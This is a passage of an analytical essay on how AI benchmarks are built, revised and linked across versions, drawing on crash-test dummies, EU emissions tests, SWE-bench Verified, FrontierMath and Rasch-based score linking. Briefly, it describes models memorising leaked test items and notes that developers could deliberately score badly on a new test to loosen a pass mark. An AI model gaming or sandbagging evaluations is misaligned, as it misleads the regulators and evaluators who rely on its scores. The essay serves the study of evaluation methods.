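It is doubtful how far this applies to today's language models. ImageNet contestants mostly trained on the same images, so a better score usually meant a better design. Language-model developers choose their own training data, and some include far more material resembling the tests than others do. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner argued in 2024 that one family of models can seem superior to another only because it was trained more on the kind of task in the test. They proposed training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. This would restore a common training set, which the original common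 task method had and most current benchmarks have dropped.

Even ImageNet's rankings became less informative near the top. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected more careful labels for its test images and found that recent models' gains were substantially smaller than the original labels suggested, because developers had begun to learn the quirks of the labelling.

### Better systems, neglected instruments

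Shared benchmarks have been useful to people building systems. The contests settled the dispute over speech recognition within two years, search researchers got test collections that few of them could have afforded, and ImageNet drew attention to a method that most of the field had dismissed. In each case, the benchmark only had to rank better systems above worse ones.

Shared benchmarks have a much weaker record on measurement. Voorhees's study of assessors and the contest for translation metrics were serious research on what scores mean, but both depended on organisers who treated the test as something to investigate. Elsewhere, a researcher could build a career on raising a score and had much less to gain from asking whether a higher score reflected real progress. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, observe that the field's usual idea of rigor includes testing on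 large benchmarks against many competitors, but may not require proof that those benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. In 2021 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, introduced a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks so that people who do this work can get credit for it. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that it would be enough, because researchers were already creating plenty of new datasets that others then ignored.

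Shared benchmarks in machine learning, whose success supporters of standards often cite, have mostly helped researchers build better models. A government that wants to know whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack needs an absolute measure of that ability, which a reliable ranking of models does not provide.

### Lock-in without a law

Researchers concentrated on a few benchmarks mostly because reviewers expected familiar ones and authors wanted to compare their results with earlier work. Public agencies also had influence, since DARPA attached grants to its contests and NIST's use of BLEU lent the metric authority. No law required anyone to report BLEU or train on ImageNet, and no standards body had approved either.

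This weakens the argument of critics of early standards, who blame official status for pushing rival methods aside, because it means that keeping governments out of AI evaluation would not keep it diverse.

The same history also gives critics some support. Translation researchers took more than 15 years to reduce their reliance on BLEU, even though any of them could have stopped using it at any time. A legal mandate would remove that freedom. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe how the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks in several provisions, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, so the law is starting to rely on these tests just as researchers are finding more problems with them.

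Supporters can answer that a formal standard could include what the informal ones lacked, such as a maintainer, fixed scoring rules and regular tests of the official metric against alternatives. WMT shows that such tests can work, but that they change practice slowly if nobody has to act on the results. This history does not support making a standard compulsory, however. Researchers joined TREC and the ImageNet contest because they found them useful, and when TREC's collections became too small for web search, the search companies were free to use their own.

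## What it costs to revise a software test and a physical one

By 2020 any translation researcher could download a better metric than BLEU in a few minutes, yet many papers still report BLEU. This weakens the usual reply to worries about lock-in, that AI tests are software, so a committee that standardizes a bad one can simply issue a better one. People who give this reply treat revision as a single job, but it has at least six parts. Suppose someone finds that 40 of the 500 answers in the science test's key are wrong.

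| Part of the revision | What it means for the science test | What software saves |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the test | Correct the 40 answers | Nearly everything: the edit takes minutes and every user can have the new file the same day |
| Validating the new version | Have chemists check the corrections and the other 460 answers | Some checking time, if AI can pick out suspicious answers |
| Rerunning old systems | Score earlier models on the new version | A lot for multiple-choice tests, much less for agents |
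| Restoring comparability | Work out what an old score of 80% equals on the new version | The calculation, but not the data it needs |
| Resetting pass marks | Decide whether the 85% threshold should move | Nothing |
| Getting institutions to adopt it | Persuade laboratories, buyers and regulators to switch | Delivery of the file |

In two well-known examples from the car industry, equipment accounts for only part of the delay in revising a physical test. Physical tests are supposed to be harder to revise than software tests because changing one can mean building new equipment.

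### Crash-test dummies

General Motors introduced the Hybrid III, a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, in 1976. It had a more lifelike neck and chest than the Hybrid II, which US regulations then required for frontal crash tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepted the Hybrid III as an alternative in July 1986 and made it the only dummy allowed from September 1997. The equipment had existed for 21 years by then, so most of the delay came from reaching agreement on the switch. Manufacturers had designed their cars to pass with the Hybrid II, and a car that passed with one dummy might not pass with the other.

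The Hybrid III's successor has taken longer. THOR came out of research on a more advanced dummy that NHTSA began funding in the 1980s. It tracks the ribs at four points, whereas the Hybrid III measures how far the breastbone moves towards the spine at only one. The early part of this delay came from the equipment, which engineers redesigned several times to make it more durable and more like a human body. But Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for European car buyers, put THOR into its frontal test in 2020, and NHTSA did not formally propose adding the same dummy to its regulations until September 2023. A ratings programme can change its own rules, whereas a regulator has to publish a specification exact enough for any manufacturer to build the same dummy, then collect and answer objections.

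A new dummy also makes the old pass marks unusable. US rules allow the Hybrid III's chest to compress by up to 63 millimetres in a frontal crash. That limit doesn't work for THOR, because its chest has a different stiffness and it measures compression in different places. Researchers have to use tests on human bodies to work out how THOR's readings relate to broken ribs. An AI company that replaces one benchmark with another can't carry over an 85% threshold either, and it often has no injury data from which to set a new one.

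### Europe's emissions test

Until 2017, the European Union measured cars' fuel use and emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car sat on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds for 20 minutes. The urban part of the pattern dated from 1970, and its acceleration was gentler than most people's driving. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official figures with records from real drivers. Cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. The gap widened partly because manufacturers got better at exploiting the test's loopholes, much as AI developers can tailor a model to a benchmark.

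Governments began work on a replacement through the United Nations in the late 2000s and adopted it in March 2014. The EU required the new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), for new car types from September 2017 and for nearly all new cars a year later. The old and new tests both use rollers and exhaust analysers, so laboratories did not have to wait for new technology. Governments spent most of the decade reaching agreement, first among countries with different roads and cars, and then on how the new test would affect existing law.

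In 2009 the EU had set a target of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the average new car, as measured by the NEDC. The same car typically emits more under WLTP, so keeping the number would have made the law much stricter. The EU instead had manufacturers produce both figures for the cars they sold in 2020, using a simulation to estimate the NEDC one, and then calculated a new starting point for each manufacturer:

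new target = average WLTP emissions in 2020 × (NEDC target ÷ average NEDC emissions in 2020)

If a manufacturer's cars averaged 120 grams under WLTP and 100 under the NEDC, and its NEDC target was 95, its new target was 120 × 95/100 = 114 grams, so it still had to cut emissions by 5%. The formula also gave manufacturers a looser target if they reported a higher WLTP figure in 2020. Reporting 126 grams would have raised this manufacturer's target to 119.7. The European Commission found signs in 2018 that manufacturers were declaring higher values than they measured, and changed the rules to base the calculation on measurements. If an AI regulator used developers' own results on the old and new tests to reset a pass mark, developers would have a similar reason to do badly on the new test.

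Equipment did cause trouble at the end, when manufacturers had to retest their whole ranges before September 2018 and several ran short of testing capacity. According to the industry association ACEA, new car registrations in the EU rose by 31% in August 2018, as dealers sold cars approved under the old test, and fell by 23.5% in September. The disruption lasted months, while reaching the agreement took roughly ten years.

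### What it took to check SWE-bench

Revising a software benchmark doesn't require physical equipment such as rollers and dummies, but someone still has to check whether the new version is good. The coding benchmark SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and some of its automated tests rejected correct fixes. For SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed independently by three software engineers, a total of 5,097 reviews, and kept 500 of the problems.

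SWE-bench Verified still had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every reported fault. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Another 18.8% tested for features that the instructions had left out. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark described only the third but tested for all of them.

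OpenAI did not publish the cost of the 2024 review or the later audit. If each individual check took half an hour and cost $50, which is only a guess, the 2024 review would have cost about $255,000, and the audit, which involved at least 828 checks, would have cost at least about $41,000. Deleting the 82 faulty problems would have taken a few minutes.

The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person, so a model that relied only on skill would probably score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark could show little further progress.

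OpenAI could have repaired the faulty tests, but not the leaks. It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns about each problem to see whether they had memorised it. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them it drew on release notes for a later version of the software. A leaked problem has to be replaced, and the replacement has to be written and validated from scratch.

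In February 2026, 18 months after publishing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but OpenAI later audited that benchmark and found about 30% of it broken. Epoch AI still runs SWE-bench Verified, but labels it "Flawed" and uses only the 484 tasks that work on its systems.

These faults also matter for pass marks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's safety framework. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable than it is, so a company relying on it might notice too late that a model had reached that level.

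### FrontierMath: repaired in a month, saturated three months later

Epoch AI's FrontierMath gives a better example of fast repair. It is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, written by experts. Tier 4, added in July 2025, holds the hardest, at research level. On 11 May 2026, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the organisation announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version 32 days later, after people had reviewed the problems as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes:

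| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The changes affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. AI helped with the second part of revision, validation, which is usually slow because people have to do it. As models improve, they may make this kind of checking much faster, at least in mathematics, where a reviewer can confirm an error by working through the problem.

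The 32 days exclude the time the errors went unnoticed. Some Tier 4 problems had been wrong for ten months before the announcement, and some in Tiers 1–3 for longer. Epoch kept the problems secret to prevent leaks, so outsiders could not report mistakes as they did for Terminal-Bench. Maintainers who keep a benchmark secret to prevent memorisation need to pay for regular audits.

An earlier repair shows when old systems need rerunning. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems found in January 2026. The grading program for one was wrong, so Epoch regraded the answers it had already saved. Keeping full transcripts makes this kind of repair almost free. The other problem was itself wrong, so the saved answers were no use, and Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Changing the test conditions is more expensive. When Epoch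 raised each model's token budget tenfold in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, strong models.

Reruns can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model or the test. When Epoch ran Gemini 3 Pro on Tier 4, three of the 48 private problems ended in connection errors even after ten or more retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. That could have lowered the model's score by up to 6 percentage points. Grok 4 had errors on eight of the 48.

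The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models. But the test changed halfway through this rise. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the original version, solving 18 of the 48 private problems. Version 2 has 41 private problems. If all 18 correct answers still counted and the corrections made no other difference, the model's score would rise to 18/41, or 44%. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, having failed them before, its score would reach 30/41, or 73%. The revision alone could therefore have added 6 to 35 points to GPT-5.4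 Pro's score.

Most of the improvement must still be real, because a score of 97.6% on the corrected problems leaves almost none of them unsolved. Epoch reduced the uncertainty about earlier models by rescoring some of them. Their scores all rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to posts by Epoch collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

For about three months, the corrected Tier 4 was useful for comparing the best models. Regulators have used the Hybrid III for four decades, so the cost of validating it was spread over thousands of cars. A mathematics test is far cheaper to revise once, but its maintainers may have to pay for validation every year or more often.

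### Two revisions of one exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, has been corrected both quickly and slowly. According to Scale Labs, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers then invited the public to report errors until 21 March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* records that they published a final set of 2,500 questions on 3 April, 13 days later. They removed every error that people had correctly reported, along with questions a model could answer only by finding the solution online. They also kept the old rankings under a separate name, "HLE-preview", which let readers follow the change, and reported that models scored about the same on both versions.

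In July 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. These errors were harder to find. Epoch's AI reviewers could often check a calculation, but to check a claim about an obscure enzyme, a reviewer had to know the literature on it.

HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, was in use by October 2026, about 15 months after FutureHouse's report. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in its new index of AI capabilities. The revision corrected answers and also improved what the test could measure. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, a distinction the old total hid. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge.

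### The price of running agents again

Most of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam need only one answer from a model. In an agent evaluation, the model may write code, run it, read the errors and try again for hours, and the evaluator pays for every step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Their 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each.

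The strongest models can now cost more. Artificial Analysis gives the average cost per task in its October 2026 index, which mixes agent tasks with ordinary questions:

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |

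If a benchmark has 100 tasks, evaluators run each three times, and a revision requires them to retest 20 older models, they need 6,000 runs. These cost $7,620 at $1.27 per run, or $60,240 at $10.04. A government institute could afford either amount, but a university group might not be able to, and would probably keep using the old version or test only a few models. Evaluators can't simply switch to the low-effort setting to save money, because Claude Opus 5.5 then scores 23 points lower and the result describes a different use of the model.

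Even with enough money, evaluators can't always score old models on a revised test, because developers withdraw them, sometimes leaving nobody able to run them. Crash laboratories have less trouble, since they can usually still buy an old car.

### Evaluations that need people

Some evaluations measure people as well as software. In a human uplift study, researchers recruit participants, give half of them an AI model and compare how well the two groups do a task, such as growing a virus in a laboratory. To change the test, they have to recruit again.

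*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one such trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Rewriting the instructions for one task would take an hour, but measuring the effect of the new wording could take another eight weeks and another group of novices.

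Many trials also cannot recruit as many people as they need. The table uses a standard formula to estimate how many participants a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement, assuming 20% of novices finish the task without AI.

| Share finishing with AI | Participants needed at the usual threshold (p < 0.05) | At a stricter threshold (p < 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 160 | 280 |
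| 30% | 590 | 1,000 |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the stricter threshold for new claims about cause and effect. This is one of 33 guidelines intended as a blueprint for standards, and following it would raise the number of participants needed by about 70%. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies and found a median of 110 participants. Only three studies had more than 1,000. Requiring stronger evidence could therefore lead to better studies or to fewer of them.

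A developer may also update a model or its safety filters while participants in an uplift study are using it, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. Paskov and colleagues found no good precedent for this problem in other fields. The researchers they interviewed suggested versioned snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model. A snapshot makes the result reproducible, but by the time a study of mid-2025 models appears in 2026, people are using newer ones, so the study can be out of date before anyone finds a flaw in it.

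NIST's draft on "SI-driven uplift" is separate from its draft on benchmarks, which covers only automated evaluations. The separation makes sense because uplift studies take much more time and money to redo. A committee that chooses a poor prompt for an automated benchmark can correct it and rerun the models over a weekend. If the committee chooses a poor outcome measure for uplift studies, every laboratory that uses that measure may spend months and a large budget before learning that the results are of little use.

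Even an automated test may depend on expensive human work. Scores are easier to interpret when readers know how people do on the same tasks, so METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems, compared models with 61 human experts. The experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, or 568 hours of work. For HCAST, a broader set of 189 tasks, METR collected 563 human attempts that took more than 1,500 hours. If METR changes a task's time limit or tools, the old human results for that task may no longer apply.

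### Committees and laws

Getting institutions to adopt a new version is often the slowest part, and it is hardly any faster for software. ISO, the international standards organisation, says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Its rules then require a review at least every five years. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was saturated 14 months after launch, so a committee that had begun writing it into an ISO standard at launch would probably still have been discussing drafts when the test stopped being useful.

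ISO and IEC published their AI vocabulary in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its first routine review is due in 2027, but the committee can act sooner and has been working on an amendment about generative AI. A vocabulary ages slowly. "Training data" still means much the same as it did in 2022, while a list of benchmarks from that time would be almost useless today.

Guidance should be faster because it needs no formal vote, but NIST's draft on automated benchmarks was apparently still not final eight months after its comment period closed. The uplift draft has a 90-day comment period. These delays have a purpose, because the people who have to use a draft are the most likely to find its mistakes.

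Laws can cause further delay by citing one dated edition of a standard. When a US federal regulation incorporates an outside standard, it covers only the edition that the government approved, and the agency has to amend the regulation to adopt a later one. The US workplace-safety agency has for decades enforced rules that cite industry standards from around 1970, although the organisations that wrote those standards have long since replaced many of them. Similarly, a company that follows a harmonised standard in the EU is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements only if the Commission has listed that edition in the EU's official journal.

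Lawmakers have good reasons for citing dated editions. If a law required companies to pass "the current version" of a benchmark, its maintainer could change the legal requirement by uploading a file. That maintainer might be a private company, perhaps funded by a developer that has to pass the benchmark. OpenAI, for instance, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to much of it. Developers should also be able to find out which test a model will have to pass before they train it. But when a law cites a dated edition, any error in that edition stays in force until officials act, even if the maintainers corrected it years ago.

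The EU's AI Act lets the Commission update the thresholds and benchmarks for identifying models with systemic risks without new legislation. This shortens the procedure, but officials still have to notice that a benchmark has failed and agree on a replacement. In the ten-laboratory example, a standards body could set a date for all ten to switch to a new edition, but a law that cites the old edition can stop them from switching on that date, even if they all want to.

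### When revision is too easy

The opposite danger is that maintainers, because editing is easy, change a test so often that nobody can follow progress over time. Artificial Analysis launched version 4 of its index in January 2026 and version 5 in October, with several smaller updates in between. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine evaluations in the current index and 14 retired ones.

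The updates changed the scale. On 2 September 2026 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, scored 59. Eight weeks later Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58. On a single chart, the best model in October would look slightly worse than a cheap one from September. The new version also widened the gap between closed models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download or will be able to. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The newer tests may well reveal a real difference better, since more of them are private and developers can't train on the questions. But a policy adviser who saw only the headline numbers might think that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

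Even deleting easy questions can change a score substantially. One of the nine tests has 70 research-level physics problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40. If it solved all of the other 30 as well, it would score 84% on the full set. Either score would be correct, but readers need to know which set of problems it covers.

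Artificial Analysis publishes these changes, so a careful reader can allow for them. The company also knows that they disrupt its users' work. When it released version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, and acted only when it thought the old version was losing relevance. Epoch also numbers its revisions. FrontierMath went through five version numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, some of them only for an upgrade to the underlying software. The real danger is an unannounced change, such as a new default prompt or a different grading model. Physical tests offer some protection from this, because a laboratory is unlikely to replace a crash-test dummy without noticing.

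Computer engineers have dealt with this problem for longer than AI evaluators have. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium that includes competing computer makers, tests processors by timing how long they take to run a fixed set of programs. It named its main processor benchmarks after the years 1989, 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017. After releasing the 2017 version in June of that year, SPEC accepted results on the 2006 version until the following January, which gave manufacturers about seven months to report on both. SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones, and the year in each benchmark's name lets readers see which scores they should not compare.

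SPEC can also flag flawed results between versions. In early 2024 it found that an Intel compiler, which translates programs into processor instructions, contained an optimisation aimed at one of the benchmark's programs. SPEC left more than 2,600 affected results on its website, each with a notice explaining the problem. But a software test can still be slow to revise. The gaps between versions of the benchmark grew from three years to eleven, and SPEC was already collecting programs for the 2017 version by 2010. The programs have to run correctly on every member's machines, and competing members have to agree on which ones to include.

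MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, changes faster. Its organisers have generally published training results twice a year since 2021, and each round has its own version number. They also replace tasks as the industry changes. In 2025, for example, they replaced a training task based on GPT-3 with one based on the much newer Llama 3.1 405B. Companies know the timetable in advance and can plan their tests around it.

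Both organisations have an advantage over most AI evaluators because they measure time, which has an undisputed unit, so their members only have to agree on which programs represent useful work. A timetable also has to match the pace of the models. MLPerf's six-month rounds are very fast for a consortium, but they would have been too slow for the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which the best models had nearly mastered within three months.

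## How scores stay comparable when a test changes

If evaluators could convert scores between versions of a test, they would have much less reason to keep using a flawed one, as translation researchers did with BLEU. Examination boards have needed such conversions for decades, because they write new questions every year but must hold candidates to the same standard. They use statistical methods called linking to put scores from different versions on one scale. AI evaluators have started to borrow these methods, although several of the conditions that make linking work in schools don't hold for AI models.

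### One scale for questions and models

The simplest form of linking uses a formula that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, in the same units. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

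| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

An improvement from 88% to 95% therefore counts for as much as one from 50% to 73%.

Suppose model A has an ability of 2 and model B an ability of 1. On a question of difficulty 0, their log-odds of a correct answer are 2 and 1. On a question of difficulty 3, they are −1 and −2. The gap is 1 both times because the difficulty cancels, so an evaluator can compare the models with either question. In the same way, an evaluator can compare two questions using any group of models. Statisticians call this specific objectivity, and the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* lists it as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. The statistical models in NIST's AI 800-3 also estimate ability and difficulty separately.

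### Carrying a pass mark to a new version

The formula uses only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. If two teams separately estimate question difficulties for two versions of a test, their scales may have different zero points. They can find the offset by comparing their estimates for the questions that appear in both versions.

Suppose a laboratory keeps 50 of its 500 science questions and replaces the rest. The 50 have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old test's scale and −0.8 on the new one's. Since the questions are the same, the new scale must be 1.0 too low throughout, so the laboratory adds 1.0 to every ability and difficulty on it. It could also find the offset by running the same AI models on both versions of the test.

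Suppose every question on version 1 has difficulty 0, every question on version 2 has difficulty 1, and a law sets a pass mark of 70%. On version 1, a score of 70% means an ability of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A model with that ability scores about 46% on version 2.

| Ability | Score on version 1 | Score on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 46% |
| 1.50 | 82% | 62% |
| 1.85 | 86% | 70% |

If the law still required 70% after the change, a model would need an ability of 1.85 to meet it, equivalent to 86% on the old test. The requirement would have become stricter without anyone deciding to change it. For a test of dangerous abilities, where a high score triggers safety checks, the same mistake would weaken the law. A model with an ability of 1.5 would trigger the checks on version 1 but not on version 2.

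Linking through common questions requires the result for each question, which evaluators usually discard once they have a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing these results routinely and introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions. The number of models tested on each dataset ranges from 11 to 252, which is small compared with the number of students who sit school examinations. If each model attempts a question once, the 95% margin on the question's difficulty is at best about ±1.2 with 11 models and ±0.25 with 252. Averaging over 50 common questions makes the overall link more precise, but an evaluator with few models will struggle to notice that a single question has changed.

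### When the common questions leak

The common questions have been in use longest, so they have had the most time to leak. Suppose the common questions have difficulty 0, the new questions have difficulty 1, and a new generation of models has ability 1. Training on the common questions has made them as easy for these models as questions of difficulty −1. The models get 88% of the common questions right and 50% of the new ones.

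An evaluator who doesn't know about the leak still uses a difficulty of 0 for the common questions. The evaluator infers from the 88% that the models' ability is 2, and from the 50% that the new questions' difficulty is also 2. Both estimates are 1 too high, so the new models seem more capable and the new questions harder than they are. The evaluator would then convert the old 70% pass mark to 24% instead of 46%, which is too lenient if the test measures competence and too cautious if it measures danger.

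Linking through common models has the same bias if those models memorised the old version. The model with the leaked science answers scored 80% on the old questions and 55% on new ones of equal difficulty. An evaluator who linked the two sets through that model alone would conclude that the new questions were 1.19 units harder, and would lower the pass mark from 85% to 63% when it should not have changed.

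Examination boards look for common questions that have become easier relative to the others, and drop them from the link. This works when only a few questions leak. If all 50 leak, none stands out, and comparing them with the new questions doesn't help because nobody yet knows how hard the new ones are. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the common questions private. They can also check the link with open-weight models released before either version existed, although models that old may be unable to solve many of the new questions.

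### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Different benchmarks rarely share questions, but developers and evaluators run many of the same models on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses those shared models to link the benchmarks. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common, since the older one fails nearly everything that still challenges the newer one, but models released in between connect them. Epoch AI applies the method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*).

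Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
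| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers set 0 and 100. Every other model gets an estimate with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0 or 100% give little information about its capability. An organisation using this method could add a revised benchmark as a new one, with its own difficulty and slope, and leave the old results in place.

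The method describes each model with one number, which assumes that the same benchmarks are hard for every model. This is only roughly true. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the index put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in autumn 2026. On separate indices, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Replacing some mathematics benchmarks with software ones could therefore reverse the order of the two models even if neither had changed. The problem is worse when humans are on the same scale, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. To address this, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. That describes the results more fully, but a regulator with a single pass mark would have to decide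 how much each ability counts.

Using the same method also does not guarantee that scores are on the same scale. Anthropic runs its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a summary of the company's documentation. Too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

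METR used the index, the ECI, when it assessed in November 2026 how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's progress on the ECI was part of the evidence. Estimating speed from the index requires a point to mean the same at 160 as at 130, so an error in the links between easy and hard benchmarks could look like a change in the rate of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI describes the work as an early attempt and calls for better infrastructure for making the underlying scores comparable.

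### METR's revisions of its time horizon

METR uses human working time to put tasks on a scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The formula resembles Rasch's:

log-odds of success = slope × (log of the model's horizon − log of the task's human time)

METR uses the time people take on a task in place of an estimate of its difficulty. If that time tracked difficulty consistently, METR could add tasks without needing any shared between versions, because timing people on a new task would place it on the scale.

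METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that tested this in practice. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 unchanged. It also moved from its own software to Inspect. The estimated horizons changed as follows:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
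| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but estimates for old models tended to go down and those for recent models tended to go up. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over two years, that raises the projected growth from a factor of about 21 to about 48. METR ran some models under both the old and new software and found that the switch explained only a small part of the change. It thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepted a slight change in what it was estimating to get a better set of tasks.

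METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 earlier models. Developers had withdrawn some of the rest, and others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that runs them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the models from before 2023.

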